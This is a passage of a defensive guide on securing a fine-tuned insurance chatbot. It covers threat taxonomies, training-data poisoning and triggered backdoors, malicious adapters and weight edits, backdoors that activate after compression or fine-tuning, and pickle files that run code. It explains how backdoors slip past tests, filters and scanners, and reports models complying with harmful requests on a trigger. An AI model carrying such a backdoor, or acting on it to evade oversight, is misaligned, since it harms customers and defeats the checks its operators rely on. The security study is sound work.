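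ATLAS can be more detailed than the OWASP list. *LLM Threat Coverage Atlas*, an independent guide despite its confusingly similar name, matches OWASP's single entry on prompt injection to at least two ATLAS techniques, AML.T0051 for the injection itself and AML.T0068 for disguising the prompt. A tester who records only "prompt injection" loses that distinction, which matters if the insurer's filter catches plain attempts but misses disguised ones. *LLM04:2025 データおよびモデルポイズニング (Data and Model Poisoning)*, a Japanese translation of OWASP's poisoning entry, refers readers to AML.T0018, a technique for planting a backdoor in a model.

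Teams that have to work with several schemes can use published mappings between them. An appendix to the 2026 Top 10 maps its ten risks to nine other frameworks, including ATLAS. OWASP's *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk* (2026) maps 51 vulnerabilities from four lists to 25 frameworks.

The AI Exchange, a separate OWASP guide that began in 2022, distinguishes organisations that train or fine-tune a model from those that use one as supplied. This determines which threats an organisation has to handle itself. Both kinds of organisation face input threats, which OWASP's *Input threats* defines as attacks through crafted inputs to a deployed system. These include prompt injection, extracting sensitive data, copying a model and exhausting its computing resources.

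Development-time threats mainly affect whoever trains the model. If the insurer ran the downloaded model unmodified, its main task against these threats would be to choose a trustworthy supplier. Once it fine-tunes the model, it has its own development environment to protect. OWASP's *Development-time threats* lists training data, test data, model parameters and technical documentation as the sensitive material there. Test data is sensitive because a contractor who knew the insurer's test questions could plant a fault that none of them would reveal.

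### Sorting by the phase of fine-tuning

Li and colleagues deal only with fine-tuning and divide attacks by when the attacker intervenes:

- Before tuning, the attacker tampers with the model that the insurer will start from.
- During tuning, the attacker influences the weight updates through training examples or through the interface of a fine-tuning service.
- After tuning, the attacker tampers with finished adapters or merged models while people share, combine or deploy them.

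They also describe four kinds of access. An attacker may be able to add training data, read and change the weights directly, distribute a malicious adapter for others to download, or upload data to a fine-tuning service and observe the resulting model. These distinctions help a defender more than the single word "poisoning" does. If an attacker can add training data, the insurer can check its archive for suspicious conversations. That check is useless against an adapter trained elsewhere, because the insurer never sees the training examples.

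An attack's phase depends on whose fine-tuning run is being considered. Suppose a stranger publishes a malicious adapter, and the insurer merges it into the base model and then trains on its own conversations. The adapter comes from the stranger's finished run, but for the insurer the attack comes before tuning. Li and colleagues accept that attacks can cross phases, and their experiments found that a defence designed for one phase rarely works against attacks from another. The insurer therefore cannot defend only one phase.

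Their survey leaves out attacks that work only through prompts or retrieved documents, because those attacks do not change any weights. Covering the deployed assistant therefore requires a second scheme.

### The insurer's risks in each scheme

The table below compares the schemes. Some placements are matters of judgement, since the categories overlap.

| Risk to the insurer | NIST taxonomy | OWASP Top 10 (2026 rank) | MITRE ATLAS | AI Exchange | Survey of fine-tuning |
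|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The contractor plants false replies in the archive | Data or targeted poisoning | Data and model poisoning (5) | Poisoning of training data | Development-time | During tuning; training data |
| An intruder with a stolen login uploads examples to a hosted training job | Data poisoning | Data and model poisoning (5) | Poisoning of training data | Development-time | During tuning; fine-tuning interface |
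| The downloaded base model contains a backdoor | Model poisoning | Supply chain (4) | Backdoored model (AML.T0018) | Development-time, at the supplier | Before tuning; weights |
| An engineer installs a malicious adapter from a public site | Model poisoning | Supply chain (4) or poisoning (5) | Supply chain compromise | Development-time, at the supplier | After tuning; adapter distribution |
| A customer's message or document triggers an undeserved refund | Direct or indirect prompt injection | Prompt injection (1), excessive agency (3) | Prompt injection (AML.T0051) | Input | Outside its scope |
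| A customer extracts another customer's details from the model | Data extraction | Sensitive information disclosure (2) | Extraction through queries | Input | Outside its scope |
| The assistant repeats an honest mistake from the archive | Outside its scope | Misinformation (7) | No attacker technique | No clear place | No clear place |
| Ordinary training makes the assistant refuse fewer harmful requests | Outside its scope | No clear place | No attacker technique | No clear place | During tuning; no matching access type |

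The first two rows have the same label in most of the schemes, and only the survey's access types distinguish them. But they need different remedies. The insurer has to restrict who can edit the archive in one case and protect its account with the service in the other.

### Harm without an attacker

The last two rows describe accidents. Vassilev and colleagues state that their taxonomy does not cover failures outside adversarial use. Its index entry for "misaligned outputs" refers to something an attacker causes, not to an assistant that has lost some of its safety training. This limit is sensible for a taxonomy of attacks and becomes a problem only if the insurer treats the taxonomy as a complete list of what can go wrong.

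OWASP's list covers some failures that involve no attacker. Infosecurity Magazine's account of the misinformation entry includes ambiguous prompts and biased data among the causes, so the entry would cover an assistant that learned the wrong payment deadline from a support agent's honest mistake. Accidentally weakened refusals are harder to classify, because the term "fine-tuning subversion" implies an attacker.

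Li and colleagues come closest to naming the problem. They use "safety alignment drift" to mean that a model departs markedly from its original safety policy after further training, without depending on a trigger. The term also covers a model that starts to refuse harmless requests, such as a question about a claim for treatment after an overdose. Their experiments produced such drift with only benign examples. Their scheme has a phase that fits these accidental cases, but it defines a fine-tuning attack as manipulation by an attacker, and all four of its access types describe what an attacker can reach.

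Such an accident can later look like an attack. Suppose the insurer installs a new adapter in June, and in July a jailbreak that the assistant used to refuse works for a customer. Under any of the general schemes, the team would record an attack through the prompt and examine the chat box. It might block that wording and then weaken the model again in the next training run. To find the cause, the team should try the same jailbreak repeatedly on the adapter it used in May. If that adapter refuses far more often than the new one and nothing else has changed, the June training run is probably responsible.

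## Poisoned training examples and backdoors

The June training run weakened the insurer's assistant by accident, whereas an attacker who poisons the training data causes a fault on purpose. A planted behaviour that appears only when the input meets some condition is a backdoor, and the condition is its trigger. If a contractor poisons the model by falsifying every archived reply about water damage, the first tester who asks about water damage will notice. The contractor is much more likely to go undetected after falsifying only the replies about a single policy.

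### How outsiders' text reaches the training set

Each of the insurer's 20,000 conversations has at least two authors, a customer and a support agent. If the insurer uses masking, training pushes the model to reproduce only the agent's replies. A hostile customer can then write the condition for a backdoor but not the behaviour. The customer would have to get agents to write the false reply many times, perhaps by pressing for written confirmation of something untrue. The contractor can write both the condition and the behaviour without an agent's help, because they can edit both sides of a conversation.

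A customer who wants to poison an insurer's assistant has more control if the insurer trains the next version on conversations that the live assistant handled. If the customer uses prompt injection to get the assistant to write a bad reply, the conversation is a complete poisoned example, with both the prompt and the reply, and possibly no employee will have read it. Teams that generate training examples with another model take a similar risk, because the new model learns to imitate that model's mistakes.

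Attackers can also poison public datasets. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of the text in Wikipedia, or about 0.27% of a widely used pre-training collection. The paper also describes experiments that planted backdoors through preference data. In this kind of attack, the attacker influences which answers training rewards, so a team that checks only the wording of the answers could miss it.

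Nobody knows how often these attacks happen. Souly and colleagues note that attackers could infiltrate the contractors who often gather fine-tuning data, but that researchers have studied how practical this is less than they have studied the poisoning of public web text. The security company Semgrep, which is alarmed about poisoned models, acknowledges in *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* (2026) that there is no public evidence of deliberate poisoning in widely used open-source models. This is only mildly reassuring, because Semgrep also argues that nobody can reliably detect such poisoning.

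### How training ties a condition to a behaviour

Suppose that 1,000 archived conversations ask whether a policy covers water damage, and that the correct answer is always "yes". The contractor changes it to "no" in the 100 conversations about one particular home policy. A model that ignored the policy's name could do no better than give "no" a probability of 0.10 every time. Its average loss on that word would be:

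−(0.9 × ln 0.9 + 0.1 × ln 0.1) = 0.33

A model that used the policy's name could give a probability of 0.99 to "yes" in the 900 honest conversations and to "no" in the 100 altered ones, for an average loss of 0.01. Gradient descent therefore strengthens the link between that policy's name and the false answer. The honest conversations also help the contractor, because they teach the model to answer correctly everywhere else.

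A trigger can be much broader than a secret word. Li and colleagues list long text templates, topics and cues from another language among the triggers researchers have used, and conclude that a trigger is better understood as a kind of pattern than as a single string. Mada's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* describes fine-tuning five open-weight models to insert malicious code only when they worked on particular software projects. The contractor's trigger is similar. Customers with that home policy would set it off by asking about their cover, and the contractor would never have to contact the assistant.

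### Why ordinary tests still pass

Teams commonly hold back part of their data for testing. If the insurer sets aside 500 of its 20,000 conversations at random, two or three of them will probably be altered, and the test will count the false answer as correct. The backdoored model would then score slightly higher than one without the backdoor.

Questions the team writes independently avoid this problem, but they will include the trigger only by chance. A test on water damage might never mention the one affected policy. Even if it did, a single wrong answer among several hundred would look like an ordinary mistake. When the trigger is an obscure phrase, no realistic set of questions will contain it.

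Souly and colleagues tested how hard a backdoor is to detect by fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which is the same size as the insurer's model, on 1,000 examples. Of these, 100 taught it to comply with harmful requests that included a trigger phrase. The fine-tuned model complied with 96% of harmful requests that contained the phrase and refused all of those without it. It also refused 93% of requests containing a similar phrase, so a tester who tried a phrase close to the trigger would usually have missed the backdoor.

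The poisoned model scored 75% on a set of easy science questions, compared with 50% for a model fine-tuned on 1,000 examples without any poison and 95% for the original model. A team choosing between the two fine-tuned models on general ability would have picked the one with the backdoor. Souly and colleagues suggest that the poisoned model did better because its training data was more varied. They used only 100 questions per test, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but the result doesn't support relying on a drop in general ability to reveal a backdoor. The poisoned model refused 39% of harmless questions, compared with 6% for the original, but the clean fine-tuned model also refused 29%.

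### The 250-document study

Most earlier research on poisoned pre-training data assumed that an attacker controlled some percentage of it. Larger models train on more text, so controlling a fixed percentage of it would require an attacker to write an implausible amount. Souly and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities tested whether a fixed number of poisoned documents would be enough.

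The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch, normally on 20 tokens of text for each weight. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. They also trained the two smaller models on half and on twice the usual amount of text, and ran every combination three times, for 72 models in all. According to Anthropic, each poisoned document consisted of the opening of an ordinary text, then the trigger phrase, then 400 to 900 randomly chosen tokens.

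The planted behaviour was harmless, as the model simply wrote gibberish after the trigger phrase. The researchers chose it partly because they could measure it during pre-training using perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token. If a model gives every token a probability of 0.10, its perplexity is 10. The researchers counted an attack as successful if perplexity rose by more than 50 after the trigger.

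The attack failed on every model size with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded on all of them with 250, raising perplexity by more than 200. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text for the largest model and 0.0035% for the smallest. Anthropic's charts for 250 documents show a final rise in perplexity of about 240 for the smallest model and roughly 400 to 500 for the other three, which is evidence against the idea that a larger training set dilutes the poison.

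In a second experiment, Souly and colleagues resumed training an existing model with 6.9 billion weights and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poisoned share of the data from 0.1% to 5%. Attack success again followed the number of poisoned examples the model had seen. The attack needed more examples when they were packed densely into batches, perhaps because the model needs a certain number of separate training steps to learn the behaviour. Shuffling a training set, which is normal practice, spreads the examples out. In the insurer's run of 625 steps, shuffling would spread 250 poisoned conversations across roughly 200 steps.

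These results are evidence about how models learn backdoors, but weaker evidence that anyone can corrupt a commercial assistant with 250 web pages. Souly and colleagues did not show that a pre-training attack can survive the later training that turns a model into an assistant. Anthropic also says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more complex behaviours, such as writing insecure code or getting around safety training.

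### Smaller numbers in fine-tuning

The study's separate fine-tuning experiments are more relevant to the insurer. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests that it would normally refuse. They fine-tuned it on a mixture of harmless instructions, harmful requests followed by refusals, and harmful requests with a trigger followed by harmful answers. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 made very little difference to the attack success rate, which depended far more on the number of poisoned examples.

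They found the same pattern in GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, which they fine-tuned through the company's service. They needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to make it switch to German more than 80% of the time after a trigger, whether the whole training set contained 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. The training settings had a larger effect. On a set of 1,000, the number needed fell from 90 to 20 when they raised the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, to 16 times its lowest setting. So there is no number of suspicious examples, including 250, below which a team can safely ignore them.

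Digital Trends' *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI* describes a 2026 experiment by Katie Paxton-Fear, a cybersecurity lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University who also works for Semgrep. She first fine-tuned an open-weight model to swap JavaScript coding conventions, even when a user told it not to. She then tried to plant a backdoor. After ten poisoned examples, the model reliably wrote code with a flaw that lets attackers run their own commands on another person's machine. The work took about an hour and cost under $100.

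Anthropic thought that some behaviours, including writing insecure code, might be harder to plant, but Paxton-Fear's result suggests that insecure code is not necessarily harder to plant through fine-tuning. Digital Trends gives no attack success rate, though, so "reliably" is hard to compare with the 80% threshold in the GPT-3.5 experiments. Paxton-Fear also ran the training herself, whereas the insurer's contractor can only slip examples into a run whose settings and other data someone else chose, and may need more poisoned examples.

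One researcher found larger models easier to compromise than smaller ones. But when Li and colleagues tested several kinds of attack under the same conditions, success depended heavily on the particular model and did not rise steadily with size. They also tested cross-lingual transfer, in which a backdoor planted with examples in one language works in others. Earlier research had reported nearly perfect transfer in larger models, but it failed completely in the models of 1 to 4 billion weights that Li and colleagues tested.

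That failure limits how far a backdoor spreads between languages, but it is consistent with the finding that small models learn backdoors easily. Souly and colleagues planted backdoors in models as small as 600 million weights, but did not test whether the behaviour transferred to another language. The insurer's model has 8 billion weights, which is outside the range where transfer failed. If the insurer checked its English conversations closely and its Spanish ones hardly at all, it could not assume that a backdoor in the Spanish data would affect only Spanish conversations.

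### A fixed count against a growing archive

Suppose an attack on the insurer takes 250 poisoned conversations, and the security team reads 200 random conversations before each training run.

| Size of archive | Share that is poisoned | Chance that the 200 include at least one | Number to read for a 92% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 1.25% | 92% | 200 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.025% | 5% | About 10,000 |

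If the attacker had to control 1.25% of the data, the larger archive would require 12,500 poisoned conversations, and the insurer would become safer as it collected more. If the attacker instead needs a fixed number of poisoned conversations, the work is the same for either archive, but reviewers have fifty times as much to read in the larger one. If ten examples are enough, even the smaller archive looks less secure, because the reader has only about a 10% chance of seeing one of them among the 200 and would still have to recognise it.

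The number of poisoned examples an attack needs may not be perfectly fixed. Souly and colleagues fitted equations to their fine-tuning results and found that it grows roughly with log log n, where n is the size of the dataset. Expanding the dataset from 20,000 examples to a million would raise the number needed by about 15%. They caution that a slightly different range of data could yield a different equation, but any growth that slow would make little difference to an attacker.

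Anthropic argues that there is reason to be less worried, because an attacker's main difficulty was always getting chosen material into the training set, not the number of examples needed. This is a fair point about strangers who publish web pages and hope that a developer collects them, but it doesn't apply to the contractor, who already has access to the archive.

### What each control on the data misses

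A provenance record shows who wrote each conversation, who edited it and when. The team should also keep a dated copy of every training set, with a cryptographic fingerprint that would reveal later changes. Semgrep wants provenance standards for AI models. The flyingpenguin blog post *Why Semgrep Is Wrong About Open Weights* disputes most of Semgrep's reasoning but agrees on this point, and adds that retraining from data with a verified origin would provide an independent check on a model. If the insurer began to suspect the contractor in August, it could run this check by removing every conversation he had edited, retraining from the same base model and comparing the two assistants.

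But the insurer can tell from the record only that the contractor changed a reply, which may have been his job, and not whether the new reply is false. A matching fingerprint confirms that a file hasn't changed since someone took the fingerprint, so a file poisoned before then will still match. Provenance is therefore most useful once someone suspects poisoning, though it can also raise suspicion if the insurer keeps the original conversations. For example, if the contractor's task was to remove customers' names, a comparison with the original would reveal any edit that turned a "yes" into a "no".

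Filters look for suspicious content, such as improbable strings of text or answers to harmful requests. They would probably catch the gibberish in the 250-document study. They are much less likely to catch a fluent statement that a policy excludes water damage, because recognizing it as false requires knowing the policy. Filters also flag some honest conversations, since real conversations contain plenty of oddities. Suppose a filter catches 90% of 250 poisoned conversations and wrongly flags 1% of the honest ones. In the archive of 20,000, it flags about 420 conversations, of which 225 are poisoned. In an archive of a million, it flags about 10,200, including the same 225. In both cases 25 poisoned conversations get through, which is more than Paxton-Fear used.

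Some backdoors can be planted using training examples that each look harmless, so a filter, or a reviewer who checks examples one at a time, can miss them. *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025) shows that the harmful behaviour need not appear in the training data, because the model can arrive at it by generalising from other examples. Souly and colleagues mention a different method, also from 2025, that taught a model how to respond to particular prompts without including those prompts or responses in its training text. These backdoors exploit the same ability that makes fine-tuning useful, which is that a model extends what it has learned to new questions.

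Deduplication removes repeated examples, so it would reduce 250 copies of the same poisoned conversation in the archive to one. An attacker can avoid this by varying the wording. Even the simple documents in the 250-document study had different openings and different gibberish, so a program that compared whole texts would have found little resemblance between them. In customer service, where agents often send stock replies, deduplication also removes most copies of the correct reply, which leaves fewer correct examples to contradict a false one. However, the experiments on dataset size suggest that extra clean data offers little protection.

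Limiting how much each person can contribute makes it harder to get poisoned examples into the training data, which Anthropic considers the attacker's main difficulty. If the insurer uses at most five conversations from any customer, an attacker needs 50 customer accounts to supply 250, and opening that many policies would be expensive and conspicuous. Two accounts are still enough to supply ten. The insurer should also limit the length of contributions, since Anthropic points out that an attacker with one guaranteed page could make the page longer. These limits don't restrain the contractor, because he changes other people's conversations. To restrain him, the insurer needs to limit each editor's changes and have a second person approve changes to replies. Someone who steals several employees' logins could still get around both measures.

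If poisoned examples get through anyway, later training on clean data can weaken their effect. When Souly and colleagues put all the poisoned examples at the start of a fine-tuning run on the Llama model and followed them with 100,000 clean ones, the attack success rate fell almost to zero. The insurer has only a fifth as many conversations, and it would need to know that they were clean. Training aimed at the planted behaviour took far less data. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, about 100 examples of German questions with English answers brought the attack success rate below 30%. But the researchers knew that the planted behaviour was a switch to German, whereas the insurer would first have to find out what its assistant was doing wrong. Methods for scanning finished models, on which Microsoft (2026) has released research, might help.

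Training on clean data does not always remove a backdoor, either. In a 2024 experiment that Souly and colleagues discuss, backdoors in models from Anthropic's Claude family survived standard safety training, and they were most persistent in the larger models. If the insurer has kept its adapter separate and trusts the base model, deleting the adapter, removing the suspect conversations and training a new adapter is safer than continuing to train the old one.

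## Base models, adapters and model files from outside

Replacing a suspect adapter with a newly trained one only helps if the base model is sound, and the insurer downloaded its base model from a public hosting site. One of its engineers may later download a stranger's adapter to save a week of work. Such a download can do harm in two unrelated ways. The file may run code when the engineer opens it, which can give an attacker control of the computer. Or it may open safely but contain weights that make the model misbehave. A safer file format can stop the file from running code, but it can still contain a backdoored model.

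### Files that run code when they open

Pickle is Python's built-in method of saving objects to a file, and many older model files use it. A pickle file is a short program for rebuilding the saved object. The loading software follows its instructions, which can include putting a number in memory, collecting items into a list, importing a function, and calling that function with given values. Model files need the last two because a function has to turn the stored bytes back into a grid of weights. But the format doesn't limit which functions a file can name. An attacker can name one that runs operating-system commands, and the loader will call it before the engineer can inspect the weights.

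The attacker's code runs with the engineer's access rights. If the engineer can read the 20,000 conversations and write to the adapter folder, so can the code. The model may still load and work normally, giving the engineer no reason to suspect anything.

PyTorch, a widely used library for training models, has reduced this risk. Since version 2.6, released in 2025, its loading function by default lets a file call only a short list of functions that rebuild weights. Earlier versions offered the same restriction as an option, but a flaw let a malicious file run code even with the option switched on.

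Hugging Face, which runs the largest public model hub, developed a format called Safetensors that contains no instructions. The file starts with a header that lists each grid's name, number type, shape and position, and the rest is raw numbers. For one of the insurer's rank-16 matrices, the header would give a shape of 16 by 4,096 at two bytes per number, so the loader would copy 131,072 bytes into memory. The format has no way to name a function, so an attacker can't include a command for the loader to run.

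A model on a hub is a folder of files, however, and safetensors covers only the weights. Code can still get in by other routes:

- **Custom loading code.** Some models come with their own Python files. Hugging Face's Transformers library runs these only if the user sets an option to trust them, but an engineer in a hurry may set it because the model won't load otherwise.
- **Chat templates.** A template is a small program that joins the system prompt and the conversation into one text for the model. A tampered template can add a hidden sentence to every conversation without changing any weights. If the serving software runs templates without restrictions, a template can also run commands on the server.
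- **Conversion tools.** To turn a pickle file into safetensors, a tool usually has to load the pickle first. The conversion machine then takes the risk that the insurer wanted to avoid.
- **Serving software.** A programming error in the software that reads model files can let a malformed file take over the program, even if the format itself contains no code.

Attackers have uploaded malicious pickle files to public hubs. In 2024 the security company JFrog reported about 100 malicious models on Hugging Face. In February 2025 ReversingLabs described two more that connected the victim's computer to the attacker's. The hub's scanner had not flagged either as unsafe.

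By April 2025 the security company Protect AI had scanned 4.47 million model versions on Hugging Face and reported 352,000 "unsafe/suspicious" issues in 51,700 models. Not all of these issues are attacks, because scanners flag files for calling functions that could do harm, and some harmless files call such functions. The total is better evidence of how much a reviewer would have to check than of how many attackers are at work.

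### Backdoors in downloaded adapters

Someone who publishes an adapter controls all of its training data, so they can plant a backdoor without having to slip examples past anyone. They also have a convenient way to spread it, because anyone can combine two adapters by adding both changes to the same weights:

W′ = W + (change for the useful task) + (change for the backdoor)

Li and colleagues describe an attack called LoRATK that exploits this. The attacker trains one backdoored adapter and fuses it with many popular adapters from the community, with no further training. Each fused adapter still does its advertised job, which is why people would download it. Another method, CBA, doesn't need the data the original adapter's author used. In tests on six public adapters, a scanner that examines adapter weights detected none of the backdoors CBA planted.

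A small adapter can hold a backdoor that is hard to remove. Li and colleagues trained adapters for five models with 1 to 4 billion weights, using 440 examples, 20 of which contained a trigger. With the trigger present, the models complied with 56% to 96% of harmful requests. The researchers then trained each model on 50 examples of refusals. Compliance fell from 56% to 6% in one safety-trained model but rose from 82% to 88% in another. The rise is only three of the 50 test requests, so it may be chance, but the training failed to remove that backdoor.

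Backdoors that make a model misuse a tool were harder to plant this way. Li and colleagues could not plant them effectively with LoRA in their small models and had to update all the weights. Earlier work had succeeded with LoRA in models of 6 to 13 billion weights, a range that includes the insurer's model.

If a publisher offers only a merged model, the insurer can partly check the publisher's description of it by subtracting the official base model's weights. If the publisher claims to have merged a rank-16 adapter that touches only certain layers, the difference should, apart from rounding, have a rank of at most 16 in those layers and be zero in every other layer. A mismatch would show that the description is wrong, but a match wouldn't rule out a backdoor, because a backdoor can fit within the same layers and rank.

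### Edits made directly to the weights

An attacker can also plant a backdoor without a training run. BadEdit, a 2024 method, uses about 15 examples to calculate a change to a few weight matrices that links a trigger to a chosen output. The paper reports high success rates on models from GPT-2-XL to Llama-2-13B.

The method did much worse when Li and colleagues tried it on three newer models. They tested each model on sorting film reviews by sentiment and news stories by topic. The best three of the six results were 40%, 21% and 11%, and the rest were at or near zero. Li and colleagues suggest that later layers in today's deeper networks dilute an edit confined to two layers.

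This evidence is encouraging but not very strong. Without any trigger, the 3-billion-weight Llama model classified only 50% of reviews correctly, no better than chance on a two-way choice, so the backdoor's failure in that model is hard to interpret. The tests also covered only one editing method, on models of at most 4 billion weights, and an attacker who can edit weights can usually train them instead.

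A defence can make an attack more successful, so adding one without testing it is risky. Li and colleagues applied Vaccine, a method that hardens a model against harmful fine-tuning, before the weight edit. On the smallest model's sentiment task, the attack success rate rose from 21% to 40%.

### Behaviour that appears after compression

Teams often compress a model before deploying it by storing each weight with fewer bits, which is called quantisation. The insurer's model takes up 16 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and about 4 gigabytes at 4 bits, so the compressed version can run on a cheaper machine.

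Compression rounds a model's weights. Rounding to the nearest tenth, for example, turns both 0.26 and 0.34 into 0.3. Many different full-size models therefore become the same compressed model. Li and colleagues summarise work by Egashira and colleagues showing that an attacker can exploit this by publishing a full-size model that behaves normally but misbehaves once the user compresses it.

The attack depends on the user compressing the model, so an insurer that ran the full-size model would never see the behaviour. A team that tests the full-size model but deploys the compressed one has not tested the weights its customers use. It can avoid this by running its safety tests on the exact file it will deploy.

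### Behaviour that appears after fine-tuning

The insurer will certainly fine-tune the model, because it downloaded it for that purpose. *Watch your steps* (Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues, 2025) showed that fine-tuning itself can activate behaviour planted in the base model. The attacker doesn't need to tamper with the user's data, know what it contains or interact with the finished assistant.

The attacker simulates the victim's fine-tuning while preparing the model. At each step, they briefly fine-tune a temporary copy on general-purpose data and measure whether it misbehaves. They then adjust the original so that future copies will misbehave more, while a separate loss term keeps the original close to a normal model. Another term rewards misbehaviour after random noise has shifted the weights, which helps the attack work on training data the attacker never saw.

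In one experiment, Gloaguen and colleagues tried to remove the safety training from a Llama model with 3 billion weights. They fine-tuned the model they had prepared and a clean one on the same harmless datasets, then measured how often each complied with harmful requests.

| User's training data | Clean model | Prepared model |
|---|---|---|
| None (as downloaded) | 4.4% | 3.1% |
| General instructions | 11.0% | 55.5% |
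| Code | 42.7% | 89.9% |
| Medical questions | 22.5% | 92.1% |
| Mathematics | 24.2% | 94.7% |

As downloaded, the prepared model looked slightly safer than the clean one. A team that tested its safety only before fine-tuning would have approved it. Fine-tuning also made the clean model less safe, so the effect of the attack is the difference between the columns, not the whole right-hand figure.

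The attack works poorly when the user's data trains the model to do the opposite of the planted behaviour. In another experiment, the attacker tried to make the model insert a brand name into its answers. A Llama model with 1 billion weights did so in 48% of responses after fine-tuning on medical questions, but in 0.1% after fine-tuning on general instructions, because that data contained thousands of ordinary answers without the brand. The insurer's conversations would probably counter planted advertising in the same way. They would do less to counter a loss of refusals, since customers rarely ask an insurer for anything harmful and the archive therefore has few refusals for the model to learn from.

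The training method also matters. In repeated runs of the advertising experiment, switching from full fine-tuning to LoRA cut the rate from 43.6% to 8.8% on medical questions and from 26.1% to 3.6% on mathematics. Doubling the learning rate cut both to below 1%. Gloaguen and colleagues call the attack robust to such choices, which seems generous given these figures. A better argument for their view is that an attacker who publishes a model for thousands of people to fine-tune doesn't need to succeed with most of them.

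They tested models of at most 3 billion weights, because the rehearsals need a lot of computation. The insurer can no longer take much comfort from that limit. In *Defending Against Dormant Poisoning Attacks Across Language and Multimodal Agents*, Lee, Patil and colleagues (2026) carried out the attack on models of up to 8 billion weights, planting harmful actions instead of harmful text. One 8-billion-weight model took the planted actions in 0.3% of tests before it was fine-tuned on ordinary examples of tool use and in 97.3% afterwards. One harmless training run switched on all three kinds of behaviour planted in that model (cybercrime, disinformation and fraud).

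The harm also spread beyond the behaviour the attackers had trained. On separate tests with unfamiliar tools, the 8-billion-weight model's rate of harmful actions rose from 26% to 83%. Some of that rise could come from the loss of safety that fine-tuning ordinarily causes, which can't be ruled out because the main results for agents don't include a clean model for comparison. Lee and colleagues do give that comparison for a 4-billion-weight text model, where most of the effect came from the poisoning. After training on school mathematics, the poisoned version complied with 61.5% of harmful requests and the clean version with 9.5%.

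An attacker can also alter a base model so that it later leaks the records a user fine-tunes it on.

### Watching the model during training

Lee and colleagues also propose a defence in which the user records how a newly downloaded model behaves and trains the model to keep that behaviour. The defence relies on a poisoned model having to behave safely at first to avoid detection. It uses 50 harmful requests, the model's own response to each, and a harmless version of each request.

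Before each training step, the program previews where the step would take the model. It adds a penalty if the recorded response would become less likely on the harmful request than it was at the start, or more likely on the harmless version. For each pair:

Penalty = max(0, rise in loss on the harmful request) + max(0, fall in loss on the harmless one)

Suppose the insurer's model refuses to help forge a medical receipt, and the loss on that refusal is 0.20. If the next training step would raise the loss to 0.50, the penalty is 0.30, which pushes the model back toward refusing. A step that would lower the loss to 0.15 has no penalty, because it makes the refusal more likely. The harmless version of the request, perhaps asking for a copy of a genuine receipt, helps keep the model from learning to refuse everything.

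With this defence, the 8-billion-weight model's rate of planted actions after fine-tuning fell from 97.3% to zero. On the unfamiliar tools it fell from 83% to 26%, the same rate as before fine-tuning. The defence thus kept fine-tuning from making the model worse but did not repair the weakness it already had. When Lee and colleagues applied the defence to a clean text model, the model also refused more harmless requests, 9.6% compared with 3.6% after ordinary fine-tuning.

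A team that does not want to change its training code can test the model after training, as Gloaguen and colleagues recommend. In their experiments, the planted behaviour emerged within a few hundred steps, and one pass through the insurer's archive takes 625 steps. The insurer could therefore train a throwaway adapter and run its safety tests on the result before deciding whether to keep the base model. It should use the same method and settings as the real run, because the outcome depended heavily on them in the advertising experiment.

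### What the usual controls establish

Software teams already have controls for files from outside, and most of them carry over to models.

| Control | File replaced or altered | Code in the file | Planted behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pinned version | Stops an unnoticed update | No protection | No protection |
| Checksum | Detects a change | No protection | No protection |
| Signature | Detects a change and identifies the signer | No protection | No protection |
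| File scanner | No protection | Detects known patterns | No protection |
| Isolated loading | No protection | Limits the damage | No protection |
| Bill of materials | Helps find affected systems | Helps find affected systems | Helps find affected systems |
| Tests on the tuned model | May reveal changed behaviour | No protection | Detects what the tests provoke |

A pinned version is an exact revision of a model's folder. Pinning the revision that the team reviewed ensures that the insurer's code loads those files. If the code specifies only the model's name, it may load whatever the publisher uploaded most recently. The pin also needs to cover custom code and templates, since a publisher can change those without changing the weights.

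A checksum is a fingerprint like the one the insurer should keep for each training set, and changing even one of the model's 8 billion weights changes it. Comparing the file's checksum with the expected value is reliable only if that value comes from a trustworthy source. If the insurer reads it from the download page, an intruder who can replace the file can probably replace the checksum too.

A signature solves that problem. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, publishes a specification and tools for signing models. The publisher's program computes a fingerprint for every file in the folder, puts them in a list and signs the list with a private key. The insurer's program recomputes the fingerprints and checks the signature:

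Verify(public key, list of fingerprints, signature) → valid or invalid

An intruder who controls the hub but lacks the publisher's private key can't produce a valid signature for altered files. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described an intrusion in July 2026 and reported no evidence of tampering with public models. With signed models, users could have checked this themselves.

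The formula uses only a key, some fingerprints and a signature, and it never runs the model, so it can't detect a backdoor. If a publisher trains a backdoored model and signs it, the result is still "valid". The same happens if an honest publisher unknowingly fine-tunes a poisoned base model and signs the outcome. A valid signature shows that the key holder signed these files and that nobody has changed them since. The insurer still has to decide whether to trust the key holder's work.

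File scanners read a pickle file's instructions without running them and look for dangerous functions. Scanners that use a list of known bad functions miss any that aren't listed, so it is safer to allow only the few functions needed to rebuild the weights. Safetensors files contain no instructions to search, so they almost always pass a scan, whatever the weights do. Other methods look for backdoors in the weights themselves, but their failure on CBA's adapters limits how far the insurer can rely on them.

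Isolated loading means opening an unfamiliar file on a machine that has no passwords, customer data or network connection. If the insurer must use an old pickle file, it can convert the file there and take out only the safetensors version. Any malicious code then runs where there is little to steal, but the conversion doesn't remove a backdoor in the model's weights.

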